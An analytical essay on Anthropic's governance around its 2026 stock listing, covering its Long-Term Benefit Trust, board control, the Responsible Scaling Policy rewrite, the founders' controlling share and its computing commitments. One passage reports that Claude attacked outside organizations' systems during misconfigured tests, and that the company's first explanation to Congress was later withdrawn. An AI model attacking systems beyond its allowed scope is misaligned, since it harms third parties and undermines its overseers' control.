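Before the listing, the trust could elect its directors without management's agreement, and it used this power slowly. It could probably have elected a majority of the board by mid-2025 but did not have one until April 2026. Stein-Perlman suspected a delay much earlier. In an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, he welcomed the election of Jay Kreps, the first director the trust elected, but suspected from the timing that it was late. However, Anthropic had publicly promised in 2023 only that the trust would elect a majority within four years, and it met that promise about a year early.

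Outsiders don't know who caused the delay. If the board was slow to make its formal finding about fundraising, directors elected by the founders and investors kept the trust in a minority for longer than the certificate was meant to allow. If the trustees were slow to find candidates, they may not have thought a majority was urgent. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has praised the results without discussing the timing. When two founding trustees left in January 2026, Anthropic published his thanks for their work in appointing Kreps and Reed Hastings.

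The trust's directors also have a financial interest that the trustees lack. Financial Express reports that Hastings holds 9,410 restricted stock units, worth about $780,000 at the offer price, and that a charitable fund he established expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of stock in the offering. It also reports a proposed $3 million purchase by Chris Liddell. Hastings is rich enough that his shares probably matter little to him, and the fund's gains would go to charity. But Anthropic said in 2023 that paying directors in stock helps align them with stockholders, and the trust was meant to offset that incentive.

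### Large investors without votes

Anthropic has limited the votes its largest investors receive. Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal. Much of that is non-voting Class N stock, which Anthropic also sold in the $26 billion private placement that accompanied its listing. Finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026) reports that seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, bought shares at the offer price.

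These limits keep a handful of large companies from voting together against the trust. They protect less against the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, when Microsoft had no vote over the nonprofit but supplied OpenAI's computing power and could hire its staff. Anthropic depends on its investors in a similar way. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* puts the company's commitments at $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing the prospectus, Anthropic also agreed to sell notes worth $30 billion to Google and $42 billion to Broadcom, as The Legal 500 found in the filings.

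Anthropic is in a better position than OpenAI was, because it buys from several competing suppliers. If Google withheld computing power to punish a cautious board, Anthropic could buy more from Amazon or Microsoft. But suppliers can influence Anthropic without threatening it, because executives who need more capacity next year already have a reason to avoid decisions that would make a large partner doubt the company's growth.

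### Dropping the pledge to pause

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to make them safe (quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

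The rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that unconditional commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic explained that the old policy had required it to reduce its own models' risks whatever its competitors did, although the danger to the public depends on all developers together. It admitted that the problem it was preparing for, in which a cautious developer pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone.

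Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ most from its own promises when it comes to AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by the most capable states could not use it, or steal it, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and published reports on its progress on both. It describes the targets in its accompanying Frontier Safety Roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, kept this arrangement.

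The available account of how the change came about is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by an Anthropic employee. The employee took "significant responsibility" for the change, having pushed for it for about a year and led the work on the new policy. The employee also thought that people had too easily come to see the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

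The trustees' role is less clear. If the approval procedure was the same in February as in the July version, the board approved the rewrite after consulting the trust. The trust then had three members, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had joined the month before. It had apparently chosen three of the six directors, who could have prevented a majority if all three had objected. Consultation lets the trustees object to a change but not veto it. Neither the employee's post nor the introduction to the new policy attributes any part of the rewrite to them.

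The rewrite did give the trustees their veto over Risk Reports that rest on comparisons with competitors. GovAI sees the reports as a way for Anthropic to signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even while Anthropic proceeds, so the trustees might have to approve a report with that message. According to Anthropic, the trustees then gained rights to an outside review and regular briefings in April. The trustees may have asked for these powers in return for accepting the change, or management may have offered them.

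The old policy, if Anthropic had kept to it, would have required a pause regardless of the trustees' views. Now executives and, above them, directors decide whether to pause. The trust's choice of directors and the shortage of AI safety specialists among its trustees and directors therefore matter more than they did before February 2026. The trustees could have had good reasons to support the rewrite, because a pause by one company might only give the lead to a less careful one. But management can rewrite the policy when its promises become inconvenient, so it protects the public only if someone is prepared to resist further changes.

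### The Department of War and the summer of 2026

In the same month as the rewrite, Anthropic clashed with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, over limits on military use of Claude. Pete Hegseth, who leads the department, imposed sanctions on the company under two government supply chain security laws, according to askhoma.pages.dev's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled that the department's designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation, according to a list of public filings in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

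This pressure came from a government, and yielding would have been easier commercially. Dario Amodei later wrote that Anthropic's public stance "could have seriously damaged the company's future", in a reply to the AI safety campaigner Nathan Calvin that thezvi reproduced. Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine of its actions that troubled him, including the February rewrite, its deals for computing power and a draft federal bill that would have overridden many state laws on AI.

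Amodei answered with a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money:

- It had its first models of the powerful Mythos class in February but did not release them generally until June. Until then, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence, and Amodei thought it had probably given up much of a lead of several months.
- Its filters against biological weapons also block legitimate biologists, and competitors use this to sell against it.
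- It refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, including those operating through third countries.
- It supported California's law on AI companies' safety reporting when doing so was politically risky.

These sacrifices are substantial and count in the company's favour, but they are weaker evidence about its governance. Amodei presented the choices as the results of a strategy Anthropic has followed for years. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier can show that careful development is possible and so raise standards for everyone. The same strategy gives management a safety argument for staying ahead of competitors. Thezvi accepted that the sacrifices were real but thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

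Management also made mistakes that an informed overseer might have caught. Claude attacked outside organizations' systems during tests that Anthropic had misconfigured. The company then told Congress in a letter that the cause was the misconfiguration and not misaligned goals, but it later withdrew that explanation. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. When a company's account of an incident is more favorable than the evidence warrants, trustees and directors have a serious problem, because they rely on the same staff for their information.

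Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer, according to a post it published on 31 August. The decision formally belonged to management, and the trust had no power to order or prevent the pause. The trustees could have urged it in their briefings, and the directors they had elected could have raised it with management. But by August Kreps had resigned, which ended the trust's majority on the board, and Cuéllar was leaving the trust for a job at the company.

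### How the founders gained a controlling share

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft prospectus. That first draft did not include the Class F share, which left control with the trust through its right to elect most of the board. The Legal 500 wrote of the later change that control was "added, not inherited".

Anthropic explained its decision by calling the seven co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. The trust's right to elect a majority of the board already made the company eligible for Nasdaq's controlled-company exemption, so qualifying for it was probably not the main reason.

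Critics object that the founders gained at the trust's expense. Thezvi concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. In the Los Angeles Times, the columnist Michael Hiltzik called their control "impregnable" by design. He found it unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and the board majority tried to correct the company's course. The trust was supposed to settle that question. Trustees who lost confidence in management would have faced the risk of a hostile vote by scattered investors before the change, but afterwards the founders they were judging would control half of the general vote.

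The reply is that the founders protect the trust from the market. Without Class F, the holders of Class A stock would have elected three directors and voted on any merger, and they could have organized an override of the trust. An activist fund that wanted faster releases could have campaigned to use these powers. The founders can now defeat any such campaign, and unlike a fund manager, they have spent their careers on the problem the trust exists to manage.

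The value of this protection depends on the vote needed to override the trust. With about 22% of the Class A votes, the founders could have blocked an override that needed 85% without any special share, but they would have needed allies to block one that needed two-thirds. Their ordinary holdings will also shrink as they sell shares and give most of their wealth to charity, while the Class F share keeps its 50.1%.

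The founders therefore had a reasonable case for some lasting power to block an override, but a share of the votes that also helps them win one is harder to justify. Anthropic could have given them a veto over attempts to weaken the trust without giving them half of the votes in favour.

The directors chosen by the trust probably agreed to the change. The board normally has to propose an amendment like this one, and from May until at least 7 October it had three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Dario Amodei's casting vote would probably not have counted, because a share that gives him and six colleagues control of the general vote looks like a conflict of interest. If the board voted during those months, the amendment would have needed the support of at least one of the trust's directors.

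The trustees probably knew about it too, because they have a right to advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, and this was a clear example. They could have replaced their directors or filled the empty seat before the vote, but there is no sign that they tried.

The trustees may have concluded that it was better to share power with mission-driven founders than with public investors. They may also have had little choice, since Anthropic needed the founders' cooperation to go public. The change was the largest shift in Anthropic's balance of power since the trust began, and the trustees have not publicly explained their view of it.

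### What Anthropic told its investors

Buyers of the stock had ample warning that the mission might cost them money, even over the long term. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the capitalized term "Company Purpose" in the October prospectus. Anthropic also wrote that it could not assure investors it would achieve that purpose, and warned that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society".

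Such warnings make it harder for stockholders to claim later that the company misled them, so they would help directors who held back a profitable model. But lawyers draft them to cover every possibility, so the warnings don't show how often Anthropic expects to sacrifice revenue.

Thezvi read the prospectus as an attempt to claim a great mission while sounding as much like an ordinary company as possible. He thought it played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He also noted that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI that helps build better AI. According to his summary, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without such AI. The company's safety policy recommends its strictest precautions for AI that can automate AI research. The directors whom the trust elects may have to decide whether the plan presented to investors has become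 too dangerous to continue.

Anthropic's public offering gave little support to earlier concerns about its trust. Some observers, including Axios, had thought investors might discount the shares because of the trust, and askhoma.pages.dev's report had predicted that it could delay the listing and lower the valuation. Anthropic set a range of $70 to $78 a share, sold at $83, and raised the number of shares from 825 million to about 980 million. The stock opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported.

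A high valuation doesn't prove that investors trust the structure. They may have thought that the mission would rarely cost them money, or that growth would make up for what it cost. The first belief would be bad for the mission, because investors who held it would feel cheated the first time the board held back an important model.

Many of the new stockholders are unlikely to take part in such a dispute. Index funds, which buy every company in a stock index, could acquire up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The stock could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, or around 10 December. Index funds must hold the stock whatever they think of Anthropic's governance, so they can't easily threaten to sell.

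Anthropic's founders and staff now have more reason to watch the share price. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, worth some $280 million, and other staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Larger sales will follow as selling restrictions end, in some cases after quarterly results. For the first year or so, a decision to delay a model could fall just before thousands of employees are due to sell.

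### The pressure of the computing bill

Anthropic's contracts for computing power may be a steadier source of pressure on its board than any investor. Thezvi put the company's commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the October filing. The Tech Portal reports that the total had reached $895.4 billion by the amended prospectus of 2 November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Finanzen.net gives a total of about $901 billion, of which some $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030.

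Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it needs the capacity. Many of its customers have no long-term contract, and the five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times. If a cautious decision drove customers to a competitor, Anthropic would lose their revenue and still owe these payments.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
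| The same rate over a full year | $68 billion |
| Commitments due within 12 months of 30 September | $69.8 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments on 30 September | $131.8 billion |
| Raised in the offering and private placement | $107.3 billion |

Payments due in the first year are therefore slightly higher than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, before wages or any other cost. Anthropic is not in immediate danger. Its cash and the money from the listing, less the founders' share of the proceeds, come to about $237 billion before fees, roughly half of what it owes by the end of 2030. But it needs revenue to keep growing quickly, and growth slowed in the third quarter. It also made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit in the second. According to Finanzen.net, the company mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power that it had to buy at short notice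 and at much higher prices.

That loss helps explain why management signs such long contracts. Buying too little capacity is also expensive, and a company that runs short may have to ration its products or its research. Management can argue that the commitments serve the mission, because safety research on frontier models needs the same machines. That is partly true, but the company still has to earn enough from the machines to cover their cost.

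The trust has little say over contracts for computing power, which look like the ordinary commercial strategy in which Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene. Yet these contracts will shape every later decision about whether to delay a model. A director who thinks a release is premature in 2028 will be voting in a year when the company owes tens of billions of dollars. The trust could reduce the problem by asking, before each large contract, how long the company could hold back its best model and still pay. It could do this without choosing suppliers or negotiating prices.

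Borrowing could add to the commercial pressure. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and Amodei told CNBC on the day of the listing that the company hoped to reach investment grade and use more debt. Lenders don't vote, so Anthropic can't reduce their influence by limiting voting rights, and they can demand higher interest from a company whose board might give up revenue.

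### No public disagreement

The trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management. As far as outsiders can tell, the trustees have never removed a director against management's wishes, refused to approve a Risk Report or publicly criticized a company decision. Their documented acts are choosing directors and new trustees.

The trustees may have had little to oppose. Anthropic's managers held back Mythos and accepted a damaging fight with the government without any known prompting from the trustees, and a trust that shares their aims would have supported both choices. Trustees can also have influence that the public doesn't see, and they have not been questioned at a trial, as Zico Kolter of OpenAI was.

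The less comforting explanation is that the trustees were in no position to disagree. They had a majority on the board for only a few weeks, were often short of members, and knew that stockholders could overrule them. The public record would look the same whether they agreed with management on the merits or didn't dare to object.

The listing may make the next disagreement easier to see. When Kreps left the board in May, Anthropic was a private company and did not have to disclose his reasons. A listed company must report a director's departure to the SEC within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must also describe the disagreement. If a Class T director quits because management released a model too early, investors and the public should now find out. The rule doesn't cover trustees, so one could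 still resign in protest without the company having to explain why.
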